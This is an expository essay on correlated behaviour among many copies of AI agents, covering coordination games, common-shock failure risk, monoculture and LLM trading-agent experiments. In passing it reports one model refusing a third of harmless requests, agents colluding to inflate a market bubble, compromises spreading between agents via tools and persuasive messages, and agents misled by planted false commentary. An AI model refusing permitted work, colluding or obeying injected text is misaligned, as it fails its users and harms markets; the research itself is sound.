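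Johnson compared five designs, ranging from identical agents to diverse agents that learned and formed groups called tribes. Identical agents overloaded the system least when capacity was less than about half of the population, while the diverse learning agents overloaded it least when capacity was higher. This reversal also appeared with 11 and 15 agents.

Johnson set each identical agent to request at random with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, so their average demand was already correct. The other agents had neither number. This advantage had nothing to do with being identical, so the result doesn't support Johnson's advice that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations should run identical cheap firmware, unless the firmware is given both numbers and randomises accordingly.

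Coin tosses alone can reproduce the crossover. In the learning designs, the agents' starting attitudes were spread evenly from always following the estimate to always opposing it, so the two tendencies roughly cancelled. Johnson reports that average demand in the group-forming design stayed at about three or four agents as capacity grew. Tossing seven fair coins gives a similar average, 3.5 heads. The table gives the calculated share of rounds with an overload.

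| Capacity | Coins weighted to C/7 | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins become the better choice between capacities of three and four, close to half the population. At a capacity of one, they overload the system in 94 percent of rounds, compared with 91.5 percent for Johnson's group-forming agents. The crossover probably reflects whether the capacity can fit an average demand of three or four, rather than how sophisticated the agents are.

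The weighted coins are also unsafe, because they make average demand equal to the capacity, so a large population overloads the system about half of the time. This is why the earlier example used a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.70.

Johnson counts holding back during an overload as a win. By that measure, some agents had win rates of 84 percent at a capacity of one, and Johnson reports that they benefit from scarcity. But the resource was usable in only 8.5 percent of rounds, and by at most one agent, so the agents got nothing in nearly all of these wins.

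### Larger and newer tests

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B choose whether to go to a bar that becomes overcrowded at seven visitors. An agent scored 10 points for going if there was room, −2 for going if the bar was overcrowded, and 1 for staying at home. The agents were always told the previous attendance, and the researchers varied how many other agents' individual choices each could see.

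Over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less, groups scored 192 when agents saw none of the others' choices and 125 when they saw all of them. Staying at home every time would have scored 128, and going independently with probability 0.44 would have scored about 530. Ilami and Heydari had tuned the prompt to produce swings in attendance, so other prompts might well score higher. The decline from 192 to 125 is better evidence that seeing more of the others' choices made the group worse off, since the prompt was otherwise the same.

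Groups may do better when agents can adjust a few at a time. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), 20 GPT-4o agents moved around a grid, talked to their neighbours and entered or left a bar that became uncomfortable at 12 visitors. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. The agents shared a model but had different positions and memories, and those inside were less likely to stay put once the bar was crowded. The prompt gave them no goal, so the experiment didn't test how well they could share the bar if they tried.

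The best test of forecasting is Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). In its main comparison, nine agents each had one job and one round left. Each could send its job to a server that processed six jobs per round or to one that processed two. All received the same prompt, which included evidence that the larger server had recovered from a failure. If seven chose the larger server and two the smaller, they would complete eight jobs. Identical agents that choose independently can complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, which happens when each has a 74 percent chance of picking the larger server.

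All five models fell short of that. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to the larger server and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88. Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents were competing did not solve the problem, as with the warning about other drivers on the two roads.

These averages could still be predicted from individual responses. For each of 72 conditions, Ezaki and colleagues used 11 groups to estimate how often an agent chose each server, then calculated how many jobs a twelfth group would complete if its members chose independently. In the 34 conditions where choices varied at all, the forecast differed from the observed average by a mean of only 0.056 jobs. Because the prompts were identical and the agents couldn't see each other's choices, the forecast would have failed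 mainly if their choices were correlated, and the averages showed no sign of that. The response rates were less stable across batches collected on different dates. When Luna agents had no evidence of the recovery, the share choosing the larger server ranged from 27 to 52 percent between batches, even though the prompt was the same. A forecast based on old measurements could therefore be quite inaccurate.

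### Giving each agent its own random number

Asking agents to randomise is not enough. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari asked groups of four agents to bring the share taking part as close as possible to one third. Reasoning models often based their choice on an identifier in the prompt, for example by taking part if its numerical value was in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had its own random identifier, this worked about as well as independent draws.

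When all four agents saw the same identifier, 91 percent of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups chose unanimously, compared with the 19 and 22 percent expected from independent draws. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced these rates only to 61 and 69 percent. Sharing an identifier did not change the average participation rate, but tests of how single agents responded to different identifiers predicted the groups' behaviour well.

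Separate identifiers can also fail. UUIDv7, a common format, begins with the time of creation, so every value currently falls in the lowest 1 percent of the range. With these identifiers, about 95 percent of agents took part instead of a third.

Giving each agent a random number generated for the purpose works better. In all 768 answers in the same experiment, agents of three models took part exactly when their private number was below one third. In the server experiment, giving each agent a different number, without instructions for using it, raised completions from 6.00 to 7.25 for Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all nine agents got the same number, Sol completed only 5.12, although the overall share of jobs sent to each server barely changed.

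Haiku, however, ignored the random numbers, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one. Instructions for using the numbers helped Haiku, but one rule lowered Luna's completions from 6.25 to 5.25. It sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and let the others choose freely, and many of the others chose the smaller server too. An operator can avoid these problems by having ordinary software, rather than the model, draw the number and choose the server.

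### Staggered requests and assigned roles

Staggering requests helps when work can wait. In the server experiment, one extra round eliminated the loss for both Luna and Haiku, because the larger server could process six jobs in the first round and the other three in the second. Delays need to differ between agents, since a fixed delay just makes them all arrive together later. Feedback can also keep agents moving together. When both servers worked normally and 16 Luna agents saw the previous round's request counts, all 16 chose the larger server, the ten it rejected switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting switched back. Jobs finished sooner when the software hid the counts.

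*HiveMind* (2026) applies methods from operating systems to coding agents that share one model service, such as limiting how many agents run at once and slowing requests when congestion appears. Preventing failed calls is especially valuable because a coding agent typically cannot recover from one in the middle of a session and loses the work it has done so far.

Unlike independent draws, assigned roles can use the full capacity every time. If 1,000 agents are numbered and a different block of 300 sits out each round, demand is exactly 700, and each agent gets access in seven rounds out of ten. But a role has to determine what the agent does. *Theory of Scene* (2026) labelled identical agents "Leader" and "Follower" in a task where they had to choose different targets. The agents completed no episodes at temperature 0 because the labels didn't specify which agent should choose which target.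 Numbering agents without giving them a rule is also unreliable. In the groups of four, Sol agents numbered 1 to 4 took part 92, 2, 100 and 34 percent of the time, an average of 2.3 participants instead of the intended 1.3.

Agents can also create roles from random numbers. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent broadcasts a random string of bits and the order of the strings determines who does what. If 1,000 agents compete for 700 places, the agents with the 700 lowest strings could take them. With 32-bit strings, the chance that at least two match is about one in 8,600. The method requires a shared channel and agents that don't deliberately choose low numbers. Agents with different owners may not meet either condition. Independent draws would then be more practical, because they need only a reasonable estimate of the capacity and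 of how many agents want to use it.

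## Failures that strike many copies at once

Copies can divide limited capacity among themselves by choosing at random, but only while they choose independently. A faulty model update, or a false report that every copy reads, can end that independence for a day. A forecast based on data from ordinary days does not show this risk.

Suppose that 1,000 copies each fail on 1 percent of days. If they fail independently, about 10 fail each day, with a standard deviation of 3.1, and a day with 30 failures practically never happens. Now suppose that a random 1 percent of days are bad, and that each copy fails with probability 50.5 percent on a bad day and 0.5 percent on any other day. The average failure rate is still 1 percent, but about 505 copies fail on a bad day and about 5 on any other day. The correlation between any two copies' failures is 0.25, which is the variance of the failure probability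 across days, 0.002475, divided by 0.01 × 0.99.

A forecast of ten failures a day is right on average, but too high for ordinary days and too low for bad ones. As with other hidden variables that copies share, only a test of many copies together can reveal the problem, and only if it includes a bad day. A 100-day test has a 37 percent chance of including no bad days, in which case the measured failure rate is about 0.5 percent, half the true rate.

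### One forecast for each shared state

Mean-field theory can handle such shocks, but its forecast must then be a distribution instead of a single number. *Mean field games with common noise* (Carmona, Delarue and Lacker, 2014) studies agents that each face their own random disturbances and one that hits everyone, called common noise. As the population grows, the individual disturbances average out but the common noise does not. The population's path therefore stays random, and the theory describes it only for a given history of the common noise.

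For copies of an agent, this means measuring a response function g(x, s), where s is a state that all the copies share, such as "normal" or "faulty update". The forecaster iterates the function for each possible sequence of states and weights each result by the probability of its sequence. In the example, the forecast is a 99 percent chance of about 5 failures and a 1 percent chance of about 505. Within each state, the finite-size error has a standard deviation of 2.2 copies on ordinary days and 15.8 on bad ones.

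If the copies also respond to each other, a brief shock can have lasting effects. Suppose majority-following copies with g(x) = 3x² − 2x³ have all settled on option B, and a false report leads 60 percent of them to choose A for one round. The share choosing A then rises to 65 percent, 72 percent and eventually 100 percent, even though the report no longer influences them. If the report had moved only 40 percent, the population would have returned to B.

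A forecaster can measure how the agent responds to any condition the copies share that fits in a prompt, such as a false news item. Tests of the agent can't show how often that condition occurs, because that depends on the outside world, and nobody can write a prompt for a fault they haven't thought of.

### Measuring the worst days

Percentiles can hide a common shock completely. In the example, the 95th percentile of daily failures is 9 with the bad days and 15 if failures are independent, so the population that sometimes loses half its copies looks safer by that measure.

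Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging over the whole tail. For a loss Y and a level τ, it is

ES_τ(Y) = [1/(1 − τ)] ∫ q_u(Y) du, with u running from τ to 1

where q_u(Y) is the value that Y stays at or below with probability u. At τ = 0.95, it is the average loss over the worst 5 percent of days. The table gives it as the share of copies that fail.

| Copies | Independent failures | One bad day in 100 |
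|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| Limit | 1.0% | 10.5% |

With independent failures, the worst days become like the average day as the population grows. With a common shock, adding copies barely helps.

### A model of a fleet of agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, turn this limit into a general formula. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, and they apply methods that bank supervisors use for linked institutions to fleets of agents that share a model. On any day, a common shock of size M strikes with probability p. Each agent's harm is the shock multiplied by that agent's exposure, which averages 1, plus a separate, independent harm with mean μ. If the shock is rarer than the tail, so that p ≤ 1 − τ, the expected shortfall of the average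 harm approaches

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

The expected harm is Mp + μ, so the shock adds an excess of Mpτ/(1 − τ), which remains however many agents there are. The example has M = 0.5, p = 0.01 and μ = 0.005. At τ = 0.95, the expected harm plus the excess is 0.105, the 10.5 percent in the table, compared with an expected harm of 1 percent.

Agents that defer to one another raise this floor. Nagaraj and Lee let each agent's harm increase by a fraction λ of the average harm among the others. If J is the shock on a given day, the fleet average then satisfies

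average = J + λ × average + μ

and therefore equals (J + μ)/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.2, every figure is 1.25 times as large, so the floor in the example rises from 10.5 to 13.1 percent. The multiplier only scales the risk that is already there. If there is no common shock, the average harm of a large fleet is higher but no more variable.

The linear formula can't hold for large λ if harm is measured as the share of copies that fail. At λ = 0.5, it predicts 1,010 failures among 1,000 copies on a bad day. Harm measured in money has no such limit, but Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their formula leaves out any saturation.

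Nagaraj and Lee's most surprising theorem removes the common shock and lets λ, the agents' deference, rise under stress. Suppose μ = 0.15 and λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3 percent of the time. Average harm then jumps from 0.167 to 0.375 under stress. Across all conditions, mean harm is 0.173 and expected shortfall is 0.292, even if every agent runs on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee describe this as common risk made out of nothing shared, which is an overstatement because the agents share the stress that makes them all more deferential at once. That stress is common noise acting through the response function. Dividing the fleet into groups that face independent stress would slowly reduce the excess of expected shortfall over the mean, from 0.119 to 0.011 with 64 groups, but a market-wide crisis would still hit every group.

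Other results depend even more directly on an assumption. In one theorem, monitoring can't lower the floor for irreversible harm because it is assumed to act only after the harmful action. In their single-agent version, Nagaraj and Lee accept that a review able to block some actions in time would weaken the conclusion. Another theorem concerns compromises that spread from agent to agent through shared tools or persuasive messages. If each compromised agent compromises on average 0.8 others through tools and 0.4 through messages, the total of 1.2 exceeds one, and an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the fleet. Adding the two numbers is valid only if an agent compromised by either route can pass the compromise on by both. If persuaded agents can only persuade others, the larger number determines whether an outbreak can spread widely, and this fleet would be safe because 0.8 is below one.

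Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration and describe estimating them as largely unsolved. Nobody has good data on how often a common shock occurs, how strongly each agent is exposed to it or how easily a compromise spreads. An organisation may have seen one such event or none. Even 300 days without a bad day would only make a rate above one in 100 unlikely. The excess is proportional to p, so if the true rate were one in 1,000, the excess would be 0.95 percentage points instead of 9.5. A herding experiment by Hansen and Lee provides some evidence on deference, as language models followed the crowd less than people had, but no experiment has tested whether deference rises under stress.

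### Algorithmic monoculture

Before anyone deployed fleets of agents, researchers worried about many organisations relying on the same algorithm, which they call algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. In 2022, Bommasani and co-workers extended the concern to systems that share only a component, such as a base model or training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes errors as perfectly correlated when institutions use the same model. This is true of a scoring program that always gives the same input the same score, but language models sample their outputs at random, so copies can respond differently to the same input.

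*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on a harder set of 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first set and 42 percent on the second. If models picked wrong answers at random, the figures would be 33 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

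Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each interview their top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of this increase comes from models correctly agreeing on which applicants are stronger. If all 20 firms ranked applicants perfectly, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75 percent would get no interview.

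Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the common objections to monoculture fail and that the stronger ones are not decisive. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, and they doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. For a fleet of agents, correlation does not change the expected number of failures, so it matters only if 505 failures in one day do more damage than 505 spread over several months, as they almost certainly would in a payment system.

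### Hard questions and shared flaws

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of easy questions correctly and 10 percent of hard ones, half of the questions are hard, and the models never influence each other. Their success probability has a variance of 0.16 across questions, so the correlation between their results is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, even though they share no flaw beyond finding the same questions hard. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 among five models on 500 calculation problems, attributes the partial overlap to differences in architecture and training, but differences in difficulty could also produce correlations of that size.

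The distinction matters for forecasting because it determines when failures coincide. A hard question is a common shock if all the copies face it on the same day. If 1,000 copies each work on a different, randomly chosen question, differences in difficulty average out, and the number of failures varies no more than it would if the copies were independent. But a faulty update affects every copy, whatever it is working on.

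Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both question sets that Kim and colleagues had used. They adjusted for each model's ability and each question's difficulty, using a standard method from psychological testing. Most of the correlation between models disappeared, and in some pairs it turned slightly negative. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a self-published study of 395 models, reports a similar result. The median agreement between models beyond chance was 0.498, while the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. The two numbers are on different scales, so their difference doesn't measure how much difficulty explains. In a further test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence remained.

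This adjustment can also hide real monoculture. The method has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in the sample shares a flaw, it labels the affected questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost independent, and the correlation appeared only after other companies' models were added. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any correlation. On the larger and more varied set, however, models still clustered by developer and model family in a way that subject matter did not explain, and they conclude that some monoculture there is real.

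The problem is worst for a fleet of identical copies. When they all fail, no one can tell from their results alone whether the task was hard or the model has a flaw. Finding out requires giving the same task to people or to quite different models.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, 22 percentage points below the rate expected from independent votes. The difficulty of the questions explained only 7 percent of this gap.

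That seems to contradict the results of Jo and colleagues, but the two studies define difficulty differently. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed. So a question that people find easy but models find confusing counts as a shared flaw in Kohli's analysis and as a hard question in Jo and colleagues' analysis.

### Different prompts, samples and vendors

Most of these measurements compare different models, so they probably overstate how independent copies of one model are. On Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions, thirty copies of one model provided little more information than one. Kohli's nine models did somewhat better, although the tasks and types of error differ too much to compare the results exactly.

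Drawing more samples from one model removes only the errors that vary between draws. In *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025), some programming tasks failed on all or nearly all attempts at all three temperatures, while others failed on only some runs. A majority vote can help only with the second kind. Raising the temperature of Kohli's judges from 0 to 0.5 left the effective number of votes at 2.2.

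Varying the prompts has also helped little. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had gpt-oss-120b attempt each of 50 competition problems eight times and chose each answer by vote. Identical prompts scored an average of 39.3 over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures of problem-solving strategies, each run once, scored 40, 40 and 38. These scores show no benefit, but single runs could not have detected a small one. Nitarach attributes the result to negative correlation between attempts, but the formula used gives −1/(N − 1) for any mixed set of N answers, so it doesn't measure correlation.

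Kohli reworded the prompt and reversed the order of the labels, again with almost no effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number to 1.9. But all nine judges received the same new prompt each time, so this doesn't test whether different prompts would make them more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) comes closer to testing that, with 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and a new prompt added less than a new family did. By the formula for the effective number, judges with a correlation of 0.53 can't be worth more than 1.9 independent ones, however many there are, and the limit at 0.34 is 2.9.

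Switching vendors therefore helps a little, but the vendor's name is a poor guide to how much. Among Kohli's judges, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best single model 90.5 percent, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions.

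Measuring difference more directly may work better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts that share patterns take less space when compressed together, so the space saved measures how similar their structure is. The paper then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests, beyond what chance and tempting wrong options would produce. This excess was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity of meaning made practically no difference. The finding is a correlation across existing models, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

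The value of using several models also depends on which bad days an operator wants to avoid. The table shows the average share of copies that fail in a large fleet split equally among models. Each model has one bad day in 100, as in the opening example, and the models' bad days are assumed to be independent.

| Models | Days with a shock | Worst 5% of days | Worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10.5% | 50.5% |
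| 2 | 2% | 10.5% | 25.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 5.9% | 7.7% |

Splitting the fleet between two models halves the size of the worst disasters but makes shocks twice as frequent, and the average over the worst 5 percent of days doesn't change. With ten models, that average falls. These are best-case results, because the evidence suggests that different models share some of their weaknesses.

Using several models also gives little protection if the fault is in an input they all receive. When Zinner gave different models the same severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became 4.3 times as common. Milder shared errors, such as one wrong piece of evidence that a model could recover from, had no clear effect on the newer models.

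## Trading agents in a financial market

When thousands of trading agents sell on the same day, they may be copying one another, acting on the same information or the same mistake, or obeying the same automatic rule. The price falls in every case, but a forecaster has to measure something different for each. Copying can be detected from how an agent responds to other agents' trades. A shared mistake appears when agents face a situation that misleads them all. The effect of an automatic rule depends on its settings and on how many accounts use it. Deliberate coordination is a separate problem. Goldstein (2026) describes learning algorithms that discover how to inflate a bubble together and then unwind it.

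### Information cascades

In an information cascade, traders ignore their own information because the evidence from earlier trades outweighs it. Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70 percent of the time. Traders act one at a time, see all earlier trades, and can buy or sell at a fixed price of 50. If the first two buy, the third infers that both had good signals. Even if the third trader's own signal is bad, it cancels only one of those, so the asset is still worth 70 on average and the third trader buys. The fourth trader therefore learns nothing from that purchase and buys for the same reason, as does everyone after.

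If traders follow their own signals until one side is two trades ahead, the cascade goes the wrong way with probability 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 percent. Adding traders doesn't lower that figure, because later traders add no information.

A price that moves with each trade prevents the cascade. Suppose the market maker, who quotes the price, resets it to the asset's expected value after every trade. Two purchases then raise the price to 84. A trader with a bad signal values the asset at only 70, and so sells.

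Cascades return if the market maker learns too slowly. Suppose it believes there is only a 15 percent chance of any news about the asset, so most trades are probably noise. Two purchases then raise the price only to 58. Informed traders know there is news and that 95 percent of trades come from other informed traders, so even those with a bad signal value the asset at 69 and can profit by following the crowd and buying.

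### Models that ignore the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models in all three of these markets. They reproduced a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded in groups of eight, but replaced the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In every round, each agent stated what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one, which showed whether the signal affected its decision.

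The table compares the professionals with the average of the four models. In the fixed-price market, where there are no figures for professionals, the models followed their signals more than 99 percent of the time.

| Decision | People, price follows trades | Models, price follows trades | People, price lags | Models, price lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on good signal, sell on bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
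| Follow one signal, no trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| No trade whatever the signal | 12% | under 1% | 17% | 0% |
| Opposite of both signals | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

These figures are weaker evidence about herding than they seem. Hansen and Lee (2026), in a revised version of the paper, estimate that the professionals traded with the crowd regardless of their signal in about 5 percent of decisions when the price followed trades and 6 percent when it lagged. The models never did, so the reduction in herding is at most 6 percentage points. When the price lagged, most of the difference in the first row comes from people declining to trade on one or both signals. The models also varied widely around their average. When the price followed trades, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98 percent of decisions and Claude 3.7 in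 71 percent, but Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 did so in 38 and 37 percent, less often than the professionals.

Hansen and Lee call following one's signal "rational", although it isn't always the most profitable choice. When the price lagged, herding would have been the better choice in 37 percent of the models' decisions. In one round, four agents had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. A Claude 3.7 agent with a bad signal calculated from that signal alone that the asset was worth 30, and sold. If it had also taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 83.

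The same neglect explains why some agents traded against the crowd. After a run of sales had pushed the price to 15.52, one agent bought despite a bad signal, because it again valued the asset at 30. Such agents can trade in unison even though they don't copy each other. If every copy values the asset at 30 or 70, depending only on its signal, they all buy when the price is below 30 and all sell when it is above 70.

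These results also show that a model's response to a crowd depends heavily on the task. Models readily followed a majority when choosing between meaningless letters, but a majority had little effect on the same models when they had a signal and a simple calculation to rely on.

The models did herd when the prompt told them to. In another version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee added a note to the prompt saying when following the crowd was the best choice. With the lagging price, agents then herded profitably in 47 percent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75 percent of decisions, while Nova Pro never did. Since the note contained the answer, this version measures obedience more than judgement, but a firm that tunes its agents for profit could produce similar behaviour.

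To see how this would affect prices, Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets of 100 rounds, using the decision frequencies from the experiments. With ordinary agents, prices approached the true value. With the instructed agents and a lagging price, prices in the typical market did so even faster, and three quarters of the markets ended within 0.13 of the true value. But a forecast of the typical market would miss the few in which a cascade started from wrong signals and was never corrected. The largest final error was 99.99 on a scale of 100.

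Hansen and Lee first labelled the signals white and blue. When they instead used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade in every decision, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. The error rate averaged over four models was about 25 percent, but in a market made up only of Claude 3.5 copies it would be 100 percent.

The experiment can't show how often agents would share a mistake in practice, because the researchers drew each agent's signal separately. Agents that read the same news would often receive the same signal. The 2026 version notes that AI could make signals more alike if traders also use it to interpret information. The comparison with humans is also limited, because it rests on four sessions of eight rounds in each market.

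In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) also reach a mixed conclusion about investors who may rush to withdraw their money. Language models were less prone to such runs than programs that learn by trial and error, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

### What remains after the sensible part of an order

Ross and colleagues studied agents that do see the same information. They divide each order into a corrective part, which pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and a residual:

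order = λG + r

Here G is the true value minus the price, and λ measures how strongly the agent trades on that gap. An agent with λ = 1.25 that sees a price of 100 and a value of 120 has a corrective order of 25 shares. If it buys 30, the residual r is 5.

The researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario, removed the part explained by the gap, and correlated the residuals for each of the 21 pairs of models. The residuals were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average scores on general ability tests. A pair's average score and whether its models shared a provider together explained 47 or 58 percent of the variation in these correlations, depending on the ability test, but sharing a provider made no significant difference.

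A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models would lower this to no less than an estimated 0.010, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.48. By the formula for the effective number, any number of such models is then equivalent to at most about 2.1 independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a lower figure from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

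The link with capability is weaker evidence than it looks. The 21 pairs come from seven models, so each model appears in six pairs, and a regression that treats the pairs as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. The method also counts sensible shared behaviour, such as every model buying a little more when analysts are optimistic, as correlated residual behaviour, so the residuals aren't necessarily mistakes. More capable models may also answer more consistently, and less random noise in their answers would raise the correlation even if their shared tendencies were no stronger.

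These correlations are between different models, and copies of one model are probably more alike. Ross and colleagues divide the residual into a part common to all agents, a part common to one model family, and a part specific to each agent. Copies share the first two parts, whereas models from different families share only the first. By that reasoning, the floor for copies should lie between 0.010 and 0.021, but the study didn't measure it. Averaging five answers also removes much of the random variation that would make individual copies' orders differ.

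### When the shared information is sound

Ross and colleagues had agents trade one asset for 100 rounds in simulated markets. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market mixed agents from one model with noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The price moved in proportion to the average order.

A mean-field calculation shows what to expect. If the price moves by δ times the average order, and the residuals average out, then one round changes the gap from G to

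(1 − δλ)G

With δ = 0.2 and λ = 1.25, a gap of 20 shrinks to 15 and then to 11.25. A larger λ closes the gap faster, but the price overshoots if δλ exceeds 1, and the swings grow if δλ exceeds 2.

In the simulations, prices tracked the true value more closely as agents replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their λ values were 1.51, 1.25 and 1.15. The models that traded more aggressively on the gap therefore did better, and the most capable of the three did worst. This fits the calculation, but three models are too few to establish a general relationship. The researchers also estimated λ from orders placed in the market, not from tests of individual agents, so they didn't forecast it. Each setting had five runs with different random seeds.

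Agents in this market received an estimate of the true value, which made their task much easier. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers post competing offers. Prices approached the competitive equilibrium less well than in human markets, and results differed substantially between model families.

### When the shared information is false

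In another test, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling agents to trade on a lower estimate. The price tracked the true value less closely as the number of agents in the market increased. With agents alone, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. When the commentary was neutral, the agents still did better than noise traders.

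Only 68 percent of Gemini's orders, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100 percent under neutral commentary. Each setting had only three runs, but the change was large and appeared in all three models.

The commentary mainly changes what the average agent does, although Ross and colleagues present this as a danger of correlated behaviour. An agent that completely believed the commentary would value an asset worth 120 at 92 to 96, and a population of such agents would trade until the price reached that range. The price would settle at the wrong level even if the agents' remaining deviations were entirely independent.

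A forecaster could therefore have found the problem by showing the commentary to one agent and recording its orders, but that test would not have shown how often so many agents would read the same false story. This case is an exception to Ross and colleagues' argument that no evaluation of an individual agent can detect such failures.

### The same risk rule in every account

Agents that manage people's savings may also trade alike because of the software around the language model. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) points to the crash of October 1987, when investors managed 60 to 90 billion dollars of shares with formulas that sold as prices fell. Kohli simulated a modern equivalent, in which AI agents manage money for many clients and trade 20 large US stocks. The stocks' underlying returns come from reshuffled blocks of real data from 1990 to 2022.

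These agents follow equations and contain no language model. Each agent's view of the stocks combines a part shared by all agents, a part shared by agents from the same provider, and a part of its own. The agent adjusts its client's portfolio when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves. It also applies automatic risk rules every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility is high, and 30 percent halve their holdings after a loss of more than 15 percent.

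The effective number of decision-makers comes from the average correlation between two clients' views:

ρ = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]

Here h is the part of an agent's view that is specific to its client, and c is the correlation between different providers' models. H is the probability that two random clients use the same provider, a measure of market concentration. Kohli sets h at 0.4, c at 0.48 and H at 0.66, which gives a correlation of 0.49 and an effective number of about 2.0, however many clients there are. With infinitely many small providers, the effective number would rise only to 3.5.

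That result depends heavily on the assumptions. The value of c comes from Ross and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence that trading agents are alike. The value of H comes from general chatbot use, where one provider accounted for 80.5 percent, and people may not choose financial agents in the same proportions. No measurement supports h = 0.4. In other simulations, Kohli varies h from 0.2 to 0.9. With the other values unchanged, that would give an effective number between 1.5 and 12.

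### Why similar views need not sink the market

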